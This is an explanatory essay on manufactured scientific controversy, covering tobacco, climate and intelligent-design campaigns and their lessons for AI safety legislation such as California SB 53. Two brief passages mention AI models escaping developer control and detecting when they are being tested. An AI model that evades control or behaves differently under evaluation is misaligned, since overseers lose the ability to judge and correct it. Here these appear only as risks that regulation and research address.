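# Manufactured scientific controversy and AI safety standards: judging claims that the science is unsettled

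## What a manufactured controversy is, and why it matters for AI rules

A manufactured controversy is a public appearance of scientific dispute that someone creates or maintains for a purpose other than finding the truth, on a question where the relevant experts largely agree. Cigarette companies began the best-known campaign of this kind in the 1950s, and makers of other profitable but risky products later copied it to delay regulation. Legislators who write safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now hear that the science of AI risk is unsettled. That claim is often accurate, but it can also be a way to delay regulation.

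Suppose two witnesses testify on a bill that would make AI companies test whether their models help people build biological weapons. Both tell the committee, in the same words, that the science is not settled. One is a biologist who has run such tests. Her volunteers did better with a chatbot than without one, but only on written exercises, and she wants to find out whether the advantage would carry over to a laboratory. The other is a lobbyist for a company that the bill would cover. He wants the session to end without a vote, and he would have said the science was not settled whatever the biologist had found.

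Real statements are about as hard to sort. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) print three passages with the subject blacked out and invite readers to guess which came from the AI debate. In 1965, a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco wanted no action without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, Fred Singer argued against climate action because the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues, writing about a California AI bill, allowed that the risks might justify precaution but thought that "current evidence suggests otherwise".

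The exercise works, but it proves less than a reader might think. If honest and tactical doubt sound alike, sounding like the tobacco industry is not evidence of sharing its motives. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against judging people who call for evidence-based AI policy by quotes out of context. Harker, in *Creating Scientific Controversies* (2015), remarks of the cigarette companies that calls for caution and further study "can sound eminently reasonable, by science's own standards". They sound reasonable because scientists often ask for more studies and are usually right to.

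### The terms

Harker, a philosopher, describes a created controversy as one in which expert communities broadly agree while the public perceives deep uncertainty. That description would also cover cases where nobody meant to mislead and the agreement was just poorly communicated. Ceccarelli (2010), in *Controversy Over Uncertainty*, a paper on the rhetoric of science, adds that someone, often a special interest group, invents the dispute for a public audience to reach a political goal.

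Delay is the usual goal, but not the only one. Ceccarelli's later article *Manufactured scientific controversy* (2011) compares doubt about global warming and South African doubt about the cause of AIDS with the campaign for intelligent design, the view that features of living things are best explained by an intelligent cause. A US federal court found in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2005) that intelligent design was not science. Its campaigners wanted a new policy of having schools "teach the controversy" over evolution. A campaign can therefore manufacture a controversy without opposing a new rule.

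A narrower term, contested-consensus framing, covers only the wording. It means describing experts as divided on a question when they largely agree. People can do this innocently, because they have read a misleading newspaper article or an outdated textbook.

Scientific consensus means broad agreement, based on evidence, among researchers with relevant expertise about a specific claim. The evidence matters because, as Miller points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, researchers may agree for all kinds of reasons, including a common enemy or a common bias. Specificity matters for AI because people speak loosely of a consensus that "AI is dangerous" or that "the risks are speculative", and neither phrase is specific enough to check.

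Doubt is honest when a person expresses it to understand a question better, and politicized when they express it to get some other result, such as escaping a rule. Because the difference lies in the purpose, the speaker's employer doesn't determine which kind it is. A company scientist can doubt honestly, and a professor with no industry money can raise doubts mainly to protect a field's reputation. A person can also have both motives, and honest doubt can serve someone else's politics, as it would if the lobbyist at the hearing quoted the biologist word for word.

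A standard of proof is how much evidence someone requires before accepting a claim or acting on it, and the amount can differ between the two. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, says that several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not concluded that their models gave such help, but they judged the possibility serious enough to act on. Miller, in a later paper on scientific dissent, favours setting the required level of certainty according to how serious the consequences of a mistake would be, which is roughly what the companies did.

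Politicized doubt about a safety rule typically aims to delay the rule or to dilute it, so that it passes with weaker duties. California offers an example of both results. The governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, in 2024, and a committee analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill that followed in 2025, SB 53, as "much narrower than its predecessor". Whether doubts about the science produced that outcome, and whether those doubts were honest, are separate questions.

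A later or lighter rule is not always worse. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. A legislator can ask for more time on those grounds without wanting to kill the bill.

### What AI safety standards require

AI safety standards are voluntary or legal rules on how developers of the most capable models should look for dangers and whom they should inform. *California SB 53* (2025) contains most of the usual parts. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties fall on those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

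Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how it decides when a model's abilities have become dangerous and what it then does about them. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how much outside evaluators took part. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Stricter standards add an independent audit of the company's work, but SB 53 requires companies only to describe how they use third parties.

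The harms in view are large ones. The State of California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
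- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

Companies also address some of the same issues voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and they add that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary.

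Many of these duties are evidence-seeking rules, which make companies document, test, report or disclose so that regulators learn more about a risk. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, one purpose of the European Union's reporting duty is to narrow the gap between what frontier companies know and what governments know. It is odd to object to such a rule because the science is unsettled, since the rule is partly a means of settling it. Casper and colleagues base their main argument on this point. A legislature that waits for evidence before requiring disclosure may be waiting for evidence that only disclosure would produce.

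### Truth and good faith

People who argue about these rules often confuse whether a claim is true with whether the speaker makes it in good faith. Answering one question does not answer the other. The table gives an example of each combination, using statements that describe some scientific matter as uncertain.

| | In good faith | In bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The writers of the *International AI Safety Report* state that evidence on some future AI risks rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. | Cigarette companies point out that many heavy smokers never fall ill, in order to cast doubt on the link with lung cancer. |
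| **False** | A smoker in 1960, going by what the newspapers print, says that doctors are still divided over whether cigarettes cause cancer. | Cigarette companies tell the public in the same years that scientists are divided, in order to keep the question open. |

A true statement made in bad faith is the easiest kind to overlook. Plenty of heavy smokers did live long lives, and a fact-checker who looked only at that statement would have passed it. But as Harker explains, it didn't weaken the case against smoking, because nobody had claimed that every smoker would get cancer, only that smoking raised the risk.

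Most people who spread a manufactured controversy probably did not create it. Harker cites polling figures showing that only half of Americans in 1960 accepted that cigarettes cause cancer, and many of the rest presumably doubted it sincerely. Accusing such people of bad faith is usually wrong, and it gives them no reason to look at the evidence again.

*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), a paper on debates about AI far more intelligent than humans, uses "misinformation" for false information and "disinformation" for misinformation intended to deceive. Neither term covers a true statement chosen to mislead. California's SB 53 is broader, forbidding a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere mistake is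 exempt only if the company had reasonable grounds for it.

Of the two, good faith is much harder to establish. Ceccarelli reports that scholars have mostly relied on leaked planning documents, such as the 1969 tobacco memo containing the line "Doubt is our product". Less often, they find a speaker who changed position when it became convenient. Before he became president of South Africa, Thabo Mbeki argued that AIDS patients should get even unproven drugs because waiting for certainty was unethical. As president, he cited scientific uncertainty as a reason to withhold treatment. When nobody has found such evidence, an outsider is mostly guessing.

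Philosophers have tried to use motive as a test. Miller describes a proposal by the historian Naomi Oreskes, under which dissent is inappropriate if the dissenting scientists act in bad faith and they or their sponsors stand to lose money from the consensus view. In *The Fight Against Doubt*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann find the commonly proposed criteria flawed and think the usual remedies could make matters worse. Nash's *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science* replies to an earlier article of theirs, arguing that leaving harmful dissent alone also has dangers, so targeting it will sometimes be reasonable. Nash seems right about that, but a charge of bad faith needs its own evidence, and it makes sense to look first at the claim, which anyone can check against the research.

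Warnings of danger can also raise suspicions about motive. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that the large AI companies do the opposite of what cigarette makers did by flooding the debate with possible future dangers. If that is right, companies can use confident warnings as tactically as confident denials.

### Which AI claims have a consensus behind them

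Manufacturing a controversy means misrepresenting an expert consensus, so a consensus must exist first. Cigarette companies had one to misrepresent, but only after the first few years of the 1950s. In 1950, a number of prominent, qualified researchers were unconvinced by the first statistical studies of smoking and lung cancer. By the mid-1950s, Harker writes, very few qualified experts still denied the connection, so a claim that had been fair in 1950, that the science was unsettled, was misleading by the end of the decade.

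Anyone who alleges a manufactured controversy about AI must first show that experts agree on the claim in question, and no obvious authority can certify that they do. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of a single body positioned to form expert consensus as one reason AI is hard to regulate. The study also extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters after adjusting for length. This gives some reason for caution about the tobacco comparison, because it doesn't fit well with the idea that industry swamps regulators with technical material through public comments. But it is only weak evidence about manufactured doubt, since a company can call the science unsettled without citing anything.

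Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI risks as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but much more indirect for risks that depend on future capabilities. Economists disagree about how far AI will reduce employment. A claim that "the science" of AI risk is settled or unsettled will therefore be true of some of these subjects and false of others.

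Documents with "consensus" in the title need the same care. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has more than 100 contributors from companies, governments, universities and civil society in 13 countries. They agree on which problems deserve research, but people can agree on that and still hold very different views of how likely a disaster is. The document separates mature subjects from immature ones. It describes the science on child safety and image-based abuse as "comparatively mature" and names standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles, so a plea for more research before acting would be weak there. Its priorities on loss of control include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, which suggests that researchers do not yet have tests they can rely on.

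Individual claims can be plainly wrong even when the wider debate is open. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that, as far as he knew, "there are no projects to build an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects). *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* cites a survey that had found 45 such projects. The paper allows that Pinker may have accurately reported what he knew, and it treats much else about superintelligence, including whether anyone will build it, as unresolved.

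## How industries have made settled science look disputed

The cigarette companies' campaign is the best-documented manufactured controversy, because lawsuits in the 1990s made the companies' internal papers public. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway used those papers in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) and named the method the "Tobacco Strategy". The companies mostly paid for, selected and publicized work by real scientists, and needed very little false science.

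### The cigarette companies' campaign

In December 1952, *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". Six months later, doctors in New York completed a study in which mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes a media frenzy over the study and a panic in the tobacco industry.

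In mid-December 1953, Paul Hahn, the president of the American Tobacco Company, brought the heads of the biggest cigarette companies to the Plaza Hotel in New York, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. They met there with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. PBS's *A Council of War* quotes two of the firm's memos from that month. One records the executives' demand for a campaign that "is entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". The other describes smoking's link with cancer as "a serious problem of public relations".

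John Hill, who ran the firm, had given up smoking in the early 1940s for his health. The historian Allan Brandt, in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, reports that Hill and his colleagues considered attacking the researchers personally or assuring the public that cigarettes were safe, but rejected both ideas as shortsighted. Hill also distrusted advertising, because everyone knows that an advertiser has something to sell, whereas scientists were thought to have no stake in the answer. He therefore wanted the companies to take control of the science. He had his staff look for the most vocal scientists who already doubted the link, especially those who distrusted statistical methods or had another theory of what causes cancer. Many of these scientists were presumably sincere in their doubts in 1953.

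The cigarette companies formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and announced it with full-page advertisements in 448 newspapers. In 1954 they hired C. C. Little, a prominent geneticist, to run it. That year the committee sent a pamphlet, "A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy", to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. Sugar producers had already set up a similar research foundation in 1943, and the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

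The committee's stated purpose was to find out whether smoking harmed people. Ten years later, the law firm Covington & Burling described most of the committee's research as "diffuse" and "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory" in a 1963 memo quoted by Tobacco Tactics.

The line "Doubt is our product" comes from a 1969 proposal at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to put defensive text into cigarette advertisements. Its writer recommended doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and as "the means of establishing a controversy". In the longer extract in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the writer adds that a controversy would give the company a chance "to put across the real facts about smoking and health". The writer may have believed that the facts favoured cigarettes, but that would not make the doubt honest, because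 the plan was to start a controversy rather than answer a question.

In 1972 Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote a memo to its president describing the industry's strategy over the previous two decades. In the memo, which SourceWatch reproduces, Panzer described a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", combined with calls for objective research as the only way to resolve the question. Doubt is harder to refute than flat denial because someone who only expresses doubt can always ask for another study.

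### What a federal court found in 2006

The United States sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade organizations in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law best known for its use against organized crime. The trial lasted about nine months, and 84 witnesses testified. Judge Gladys Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the defendants had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in "most, but not all" of the areas the government alleged.

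Kessler singles out the tobacco industry's lawyers in the introduction to her opinion, which the campaign group Clear The Air reposted in *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006). The lawyers told scientists what research to do and what to leave alone, and they vetted papers before publication. They also found "friendly" scientific witnesses, paid them enormous fees and often hid the connection.

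The companies said the ruling was "not supported by the law or the evidence presented at trial", the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported. An appeals court upheld it in part in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010, according to HHS, the US health department. The penalties were light. An earlier appeal had limited Kessler to remedies that prevent future violations, so she could not make the companies give up past profits, but she ordered them to publish corrective statements about the dangers of smoking. Those statements reached cigarette packs in 2018 and shops in 2023, according to the timeline in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*.

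According to Harker, very few experts still denied the link by the mid-1950s. Kessler found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964, but that scientists reached a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. The two accounts may be compatible, since few experts may still deny a link by the time their field formally accepts it. On Kessler's dating, however, the companies' early campaign was not yet a manufactured controversy in the strict sense. She still found it fraudulent, because the companies acknowledged the link in internal documents while denying it in public. An AI company could mislead the public in the same way about a risk on which outside experts are divided, if it had learned the answer from its own tests.

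### What fossil fuel campaigns kept and changed

Other industries followed. In *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), the epidemiologist David Michaels describes campaigns against research on beryllium, lead, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene and many other substances. Ceccarelli notes that Michaels also includes the fossil fuel industry's response to the evidence on global warming.

Like the tobacco industry, opponents of climate rules tried to postpone regulation by arguing that the science was too uncertain to act on. Ceccarelli groups one of their documents, a memo by the Republican pollster Frank Luntz, with the 1969 tobacco memo, because in both the writers acknowledged that they were using controversy as a tactic.

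The cigarette companies had built a research body headed by a respected geneticist. Opponents of climate policy also used long lists of names. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) gives the example of the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which purported to refute the consensus on climate change. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed it.

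Campaigns to cast doubt on climate science could also draw on political loyalty. Accepting that humans are warming the planet suggests a need for more regulation, which people who strongly favour free markets tend not to want. Cook and colleagues showed people a text that misrepresented how far climate scientists agree. After reading it, supporters of free markets became less accepting of human-caused warming, while people with low support for free markets became more accepting. If that holds outside the experiment, a campaign can succeed by keeping one side of politics doubtful, without persuading the public as a whole. About 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, but in surveys, members of the public estimated that figure at between 57% and 67%.

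### Funding selected questions

A company can influence what the public believes by choosing which research questions to fund, without altering any results. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute did sound and important research showing that asbestos causes lung cancer. The tobacco committee supported him, and his finding gave the cigarette companies another cause of lung cancer to talk about.

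The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call a related practice "industrial selection". Scientists often have good reasons for using different methods, and some methods suit a company better than others. Without getting anyone to change their mind or behaviour, the company gives more money to the scientists who already use a method that suits it. Those scientists then publish more and train more students.

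In one case, doctors gave patients drugs to prevent deaths from heart failure. Some researchers measured whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, assuming that a steadier heart would mean fewer deaths. Others counted deaths. The drugs did steady the heart, but they also substantially increased deaths. Companies had funded only the studies of heartbeats. AI companies could likewise fund studies whose methods favor their products, but anyone who alleges this needs evidence about the particular grants.

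### Publicizing selected results

Weatherall and colleagues built a computer simulation to find out how badly someone could mislead policymakers using only genuine results. The simulated scientists compare two options. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is new and slightly better than A, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse.

Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief in B. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times and share the results with the colleagues they are connected to. Everyone then revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The policymakers start out sceptical of B and run no trials, but they listen to some of the scientists and update by the same rule.

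The propagandist can see every scientist's results. In each round he sends the policymakers only those in which B happened to do worse than A. He does not fabricate results or influence the scientists.

Suppose that an old treatment works for 50% of patients and a new one for 60%, and that 100 teams each try the new treatment on 10 patients. The chance that a team sees four or fewer successes is the sum, for every i from 0 to 4, of

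C(10, i) × 0.6^i × 0.4^(10−i),

where C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose which i patients recover. The sum is 0.166, so about 17 teams in 100 will get a result that makes the new treatment look worse than the old one. About 20 will see exactly five successes, and the other 63 will see six or more. None of the 17 teams has made a mistake. They were unlucky, and on average they saw 3.6 successes.

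Suppose a policymaker thinks the new treatment works for either 60% or 40% of patients, and considers the two equally likely. A study in which it works for four of ten patients is 2.25 times as likely if the true rate is 40% as if it is 60%. After one such study, she should put the chance that the new treatment is better at 31%. After three such studies the chance is 8%, and after five it is below 2%. Her reasoning is correct except that she assumed the studies she was given were a fair sample.

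Hearing from scientists directly helps her, but she needs to hear from many of them. The table assumes their results are typical and, like the simulation, counts a study twice if it reaches her by both routes.

| What the policymaker sees | Successes | Success rate | What she concludes about the new treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 studies | 600 of 1,000 | 60% | Better than the old one |
| Only the 17 unfavourable studies | 61 of 170 | 36% | Worse |
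| The 17, plus 10 directly from scientists | 121 of 270 | 45% | Worse |
| The 17, plus 50 directly from scientists | 361 of 670 | 54% | Better |

She breaks even at about 24 direct reports. With fewer than that, the propagandist wins.

The full simulation behaves similarly. Under many settings, the scientists all settle on the truth while the policymakers become nearly certain of the opposite. Policymakers do better when they listen to a larger share of the scientists, when the difference between the options is large, and when the studies are big. If each team in the example had treated 100 patients, fewer than 2 teams in 100 would have seen a success rate below half, and the propagandist would have had almost nothing to send.

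Adding scientists to a field does not necessarily help policymakers. A policymaker who has time to listen to only ten people gains nothing when the field doubles in size, but a propagandist can then choose from twice as many results that are misleading by chance.

Weatherall and colleagues also modeled a propagandist who runs his own studies honestly but publishes only the ones that suit him. His best plan is to make each study as small as possible. With the resources for 1,000 trials, he could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the failures. But passing on other people's results is often a better strategy, because it costs less and people are less likely to dismiss the work because of who paid for it.

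The policymakers in the simulation do not consider who chose the studies they see, though a competent committee might. The simulation also cannot show that the strategy caused the delay in tobacco regulation. Smoking was part of ordinary life, including for doctors and legislators, and the industry gave a lot of money to politicians, so the rules might have come slowly anyway. Weatherall and colleagues argue that their results and the historical record together give strong reasons to think the strategy was an important cause of the delay. That seems right, though nobody can say how many years it added.

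Selective reporting misleads in the same way no matter who does it. A safety group that sent a legislator only the most alarming test results would mislead her, even if every result was real.

### Demanding certainty

Studies of human disease always have gaps. Researchers who compare smokers with non-smokers have to allow for other differences between the groups, and those who paint tar on mice have to argue that people respond similarly. Michaels describes scientists for hire who exploit these limitations one study at a time and hold studies with inconvenient results to stricter standards than other studies.

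This works so well because scientists can almost never meet a demand for certainty. As the sociologists William Freudenburg, Robert Gramling and Debra Davidson write in a 2008 article that Ceccarelli discusses, "most scientific findings are probabilistic and ambiguous". They found that demanding certainty can defeat or postpone a regulation even where the most prestigious scientific organizations have plainly stated a consensus. Michaels adds that industry in this way turned "what should be a debate over policy into a debate over science". A legislature can decide how much risk to accept while some doubt remains, but it is less likely to do so if everyone is arguing about whether the science is certain.

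In the simulation, scientists and the propagandist pull policymakers' beliefs in opposite directions. When the scientists pull harder, the propagandist only slows the policymakers' progress toward the truth, but when he pulls harder, every further round of scientific debate takes them further from it, because it supplies him with new stray results. A call for more research can therefore mislead policymakers as well as delay action if what follows is a series of small studies. Large studies would leave him with little to use, so it matters what kind of research someone is asking for.

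### Journalists' habit of balance

From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving the sides roughly equal time. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used this policy to insist on airtime for favourable research. Many journalists follow a similar norm even though no law requires it.

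Cook and colleagues tested how a balanced news article affects readers. They recruited a sample designed to resemble the US population, and after exclusions they had 714 people in five groups. One group of 145 read a mock article in which some scientists presented research supporting human-caused warming, and others rejected it and offered different explanations. A control group of 142 did not read the article. Everyone then estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming.

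The control group's average estimate was 68.9%, compared with 63.5% among those who had read the article. A difference that large would arise by chance slightly less than 5% of the time (p = .046), so the evidence is not strong. The article had no statistically significant effect on people's acceptance of human-caused warming or their support for climate policy. Because the control group read no article, the experiment cannot separate the effect of balance from the effect of reading contrarian arguments at all.

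In one experiment from *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler showed each of 393 people a statement about economics and the exact percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93% of the panel agreed with a statement in favour of a carbon tax and 2% disagreed. Some participants also read two short comments, one from an economist on each side, with labels that made clear how Koehler had chosen the comments.

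Even though the participants already had the full count, those who read the comments saw less agreement on the statements that nearly all the economists supported, and were less inclined to think the agreement was enough to guide government policy. The comments changed little on the statements that divided the panel. The effects were small, and Koehler did not test scientific topics. If the pattern carries over to AI, giving both sides equal time would do some harm on the few questions where experts agree and little on the many they dispute.

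Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a balanced journalist, who reported one result in favour of each option in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had reported two results at random, and balance never improved their beliefs.

### Why appeals to fairness are hard to answer

Ceccarelli thinks Michaels and others who study the production of doubt have overlooked part of how it works. They explain how a campaign makes data look unreliable. She is more interested in how it persuades an audience that scientists are debating the question, which she thinks it does by appealing to fairness, open-mindedness and freedom of inquiry.

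She distinguishes two kinds of manufactured controversy by what the campaigners want. They use an "epistemological filibuster", a term she connects with Marcus Paroske's study of AIDS policy in South Africa, to delay a policy, and a "fairplay wedge" to bring in a new one, as supporters of intelligent design tried to do in schools. In both, they present a few contrarian scientists to the public and rely on the expectation in newsrooms, courts, legislatures and classrooms that each side will get an equal hearing.

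A mainstream scientist who refuses an invitation to debate looks dogmatic and hostile to free speech, but if she accepts, the audience sees one expert on each side and may conclude that the field is evenly divided. She could point out that her opponent's work has not survived peer review, but the campaigners have prepared for that by describing peer review and academic tenure as the way an establishment silences dissenters. They present the sceptics as heroes at the start of a scientific revolution. Ceccarelli observes that many scientists then lose patience and reply with arrogant dismissal, which looks to the public like proof of the charge.

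The trap works because it appeals to good values. Dissenters are sometimes right, and the researchers who questioned the first smoking studies in 1950 had reason to. A rule against debating dissenters would exclude such researchers along with the tobacco industry's witnesses. Ceccarelli recommends that scientists learn to pay more attention to their audience and to who bears the burden of proof when they answer, and that they claim openness and democracy as their own values instead of leaving them to the other side.

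She doesn't test this advice, but two groups in Cook and colleagues' experiment are relevant to it. Before seeing the balanced article, one group read an explanation of how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse people about scientific agreement. Their average estimate of the climate consensus was 70.0%, about the same as that of people who never saw the article. The other group first read that 97% of climate scientists agree, and their average estimate was 86.1%. A committee chair could do something similar by letting both witnesses speak and telling the room how many experts hold each view. This would probably not undo the effect completely, since Koehler's participants saw an exact count and the two comments still swayed them.

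## What the Dover court found, and on what evidence

Appeals to fairness are hard to answer in public debate, partly because nobody has to hand over documents or answer questions under oath. Supporters of intelligent design had to do both in the autumn of 2005, after eleven parents sued the school district of Dover, a small town in Pennsylvania, over a statement about evolution in biology class. Judge John E. Jones III of the US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania heard the case without a jury over 21 days. On 20 December he ruled for the parents in a 139-page opinion, *Tammy Kitzmiller, et al. v. Dover Area School District, et al* (2005). In *Taken to School* (Gitschier, 2008), an interview with Jones, the interviewer recalls that many people had assumed he would side with the school board because he was a Republican and a Bush appointee.

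### The vote and the statement

On 18 October 2004, Dover's school board voted 6–3 to change the biology curriculum so that pupils would hear about "gaps/problems in Darwin's theory" and about other theories, including intelligent design. A month later, the district announced that starting in January 2005, teachers would read a statement to ninth-graders, who are about 14 years old.

According to the statement, state standards required pupils to learn Darwin's theory. The statement described the theory as "not a fact" and as having gaps "for which there is no evidence". It presented intelligent design as an explanation of the origin of life "that differs from Darwin's view" and referred anyone interested to the book *Of Pandas and People*. It also advised pupils to keep an open mind about any theory.

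Most of these sentences are defensible individually. State standards did require evolution, and every scientific theory has gaps. Jones objected that the board had singled out evolution. No other topic in biology, or in any other course, came with a warning, so pupils would conclude that evolution was unusually doubtful. They would also take "theory" to mean a hunch, even though the statement defined the word correctly. The statement gave no warning about intelligent design. Steve Fuller, a professor who testified for the board, agreed that the statement was misleading.

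The science teachers refused to read the statement. In a memo to the board they wrote, in capitals, that intelligent design was not science, and said that presenting it as science would breach their professional ethics. Administrators read the statement in the classrooms instead. Although it encouraged students to keep an open mind, the administrators added that there would be no further discussion and that teachers would not answer questions about it.

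### Religion, not doubt, was the legal question

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids any law "respecting an establishment of religion", and courts apply this clause to local bodies such as school boards. The parents could win only by showing that the policy favoured a religion, because the clause does not stop a school from teaching bad science or exaggerating the doubts about good science.

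Jones applied two tests, both of which the Supreme Court has since abandoned. Under the Lemon test, from the 1971 case *Lemon v. Kurtzman*, a policy was unconstitutional if it had no secular purpose, if its main effect was to advance or inhibit religion, or if it entangled government too closely with religion. The parents did not argue entanglement, and they needed to win on only one of the other two points.

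Under the endorsement test, a judge decides whether a reasonable observer who knows the policy's wording, its history and the community it came from would think the government was favouring a religion, whatever the officials had intended. Jones considered two such observers, a ninth-grader and an adult resident of Dover. To gauge what adults thought, he looked at 225 letters and 62 editorials about the dispute from two local newspapers. Of these, 146 letters and 45 editorials discussed it in religious terms. He treated them as evidence of how people understood the policy, not of what the board had wanted.

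A well-informed observer would also know how earlier attempts to limit the teaching of evolution had fared in court.

| Year | Case | The law in dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | *Epperson v. Arkansas* | Arkansas banned the teaching of evolution. | The Supreme Court struck down the ban. |
| 1975 | *Daniel v. Waters* | Teachers who covered evolution had to give equal time to the biblical account. | A federal appeals court struck down the law. |
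| 1982 | *McLean v. Arkansas* | Arkansas required "balanced treatment" of evolution and "creation science". | A federal trial court found that creation science was not science and struck down the law. |
| 1987 | *Edwards v. Aguillard* | Louisiana required schools that taught evolution to teach creation science too. | The Supreme Court struck down the law, which ended the teaching of creation science in public schools nationwide. |

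After each defeat, opponents of evolution asked for less or changed their vocabulary. From 1968 on they also appealed to balance, as the tobacco industry did when it asked broadcasters for equal time.

In *Edwards*, the Supreme Court compared Louisiana's stated aims with what the law did. The state said it wanted academic freedom and a more complete science curriculum. But teachers were already free to teach any scientific theory. A legislature that wanted a complete curriculum would have encouraged schools to teach every scientific theory of human origins, instead of letting them skip evolution altogether. Jones later reasoned about Dover's board in much the same way.

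The case was about religion, but Jones also ruled on whether intelligent design was science. He told Gitschier that both sides had asked for this ruling. He also thought he could not judge how the policy affected pupils without working out what intelligent design was. Having decided that it was not science, he concluded that the policy's only real effect was to advance religion.

### Why intelligent design is not science

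Jones gave three reasons, and considered any one of them sufficient:

- supporters of intelligent design accept supernatural causes as explanations;
- their main argument treats evidence against evolution as evidence for design;
- scientists have refuted their attacks on evolution.

Scientists limit themselves to testable natural explanations, a convention philosophers call methodological naturalism. No observation could count against a designer who works outside nature. The board's own experts helped the parents on this point. Scott Minnich, a microbiologist, testified that scientists would have to broaden the ground rules of science before intelligent design could qualify. Michael Behe, a biochemist and the board's lead expert, admitted that his own broader definition of science would also cover astrology. Not everyone who welcomed the result accepts this part of the reasoning. *Animadversions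 on Kitzmiller v. Dover* (Fales, 2009) calls the judge's premises about the nature of science false.

Behe's main argument was that natural selection could not have built what he calls irreducibly complex systems piece by piece. Such a system consists of several interacting parts and stops working when any one of them is missing. Natural selection can preserve only what already works, and Behe argued that every earlier version of the system would have lacked a part and done nothing. One of his examples was the bacterial flagellum, a tail that bacteria rotate like a propeller.

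The parents' experts replied that an earlier version of a system could have had a different function. Kenneth Miller, a biologist at Brown University, pointed to a simpler structure in bacteria that resembles part of the flagellum and works as a secretory system. Minnich agreed that scientists were seriously investigating whether either structure had evolved from the other or both from a common ancestor. Biologists call this kind of change in function exaptation. The palaeontologist Kevin Padian gave the well-documented example of the mammalian middle-ear bones, which evolved from jawbones. Behe had also called blood clotting irreducibly complex, but Miller cited studies showing that whale and dolphin blood clots without one of the parts, and puffer fish blood clots without three.

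In 2001 Behe wrote that his own definition had a flaw. The definition concerned removing parts from a finished system, whereas evolution has to bring parts together to make a new one. He hoped to repair the flaw in later work, but by 2005 he had not done so.

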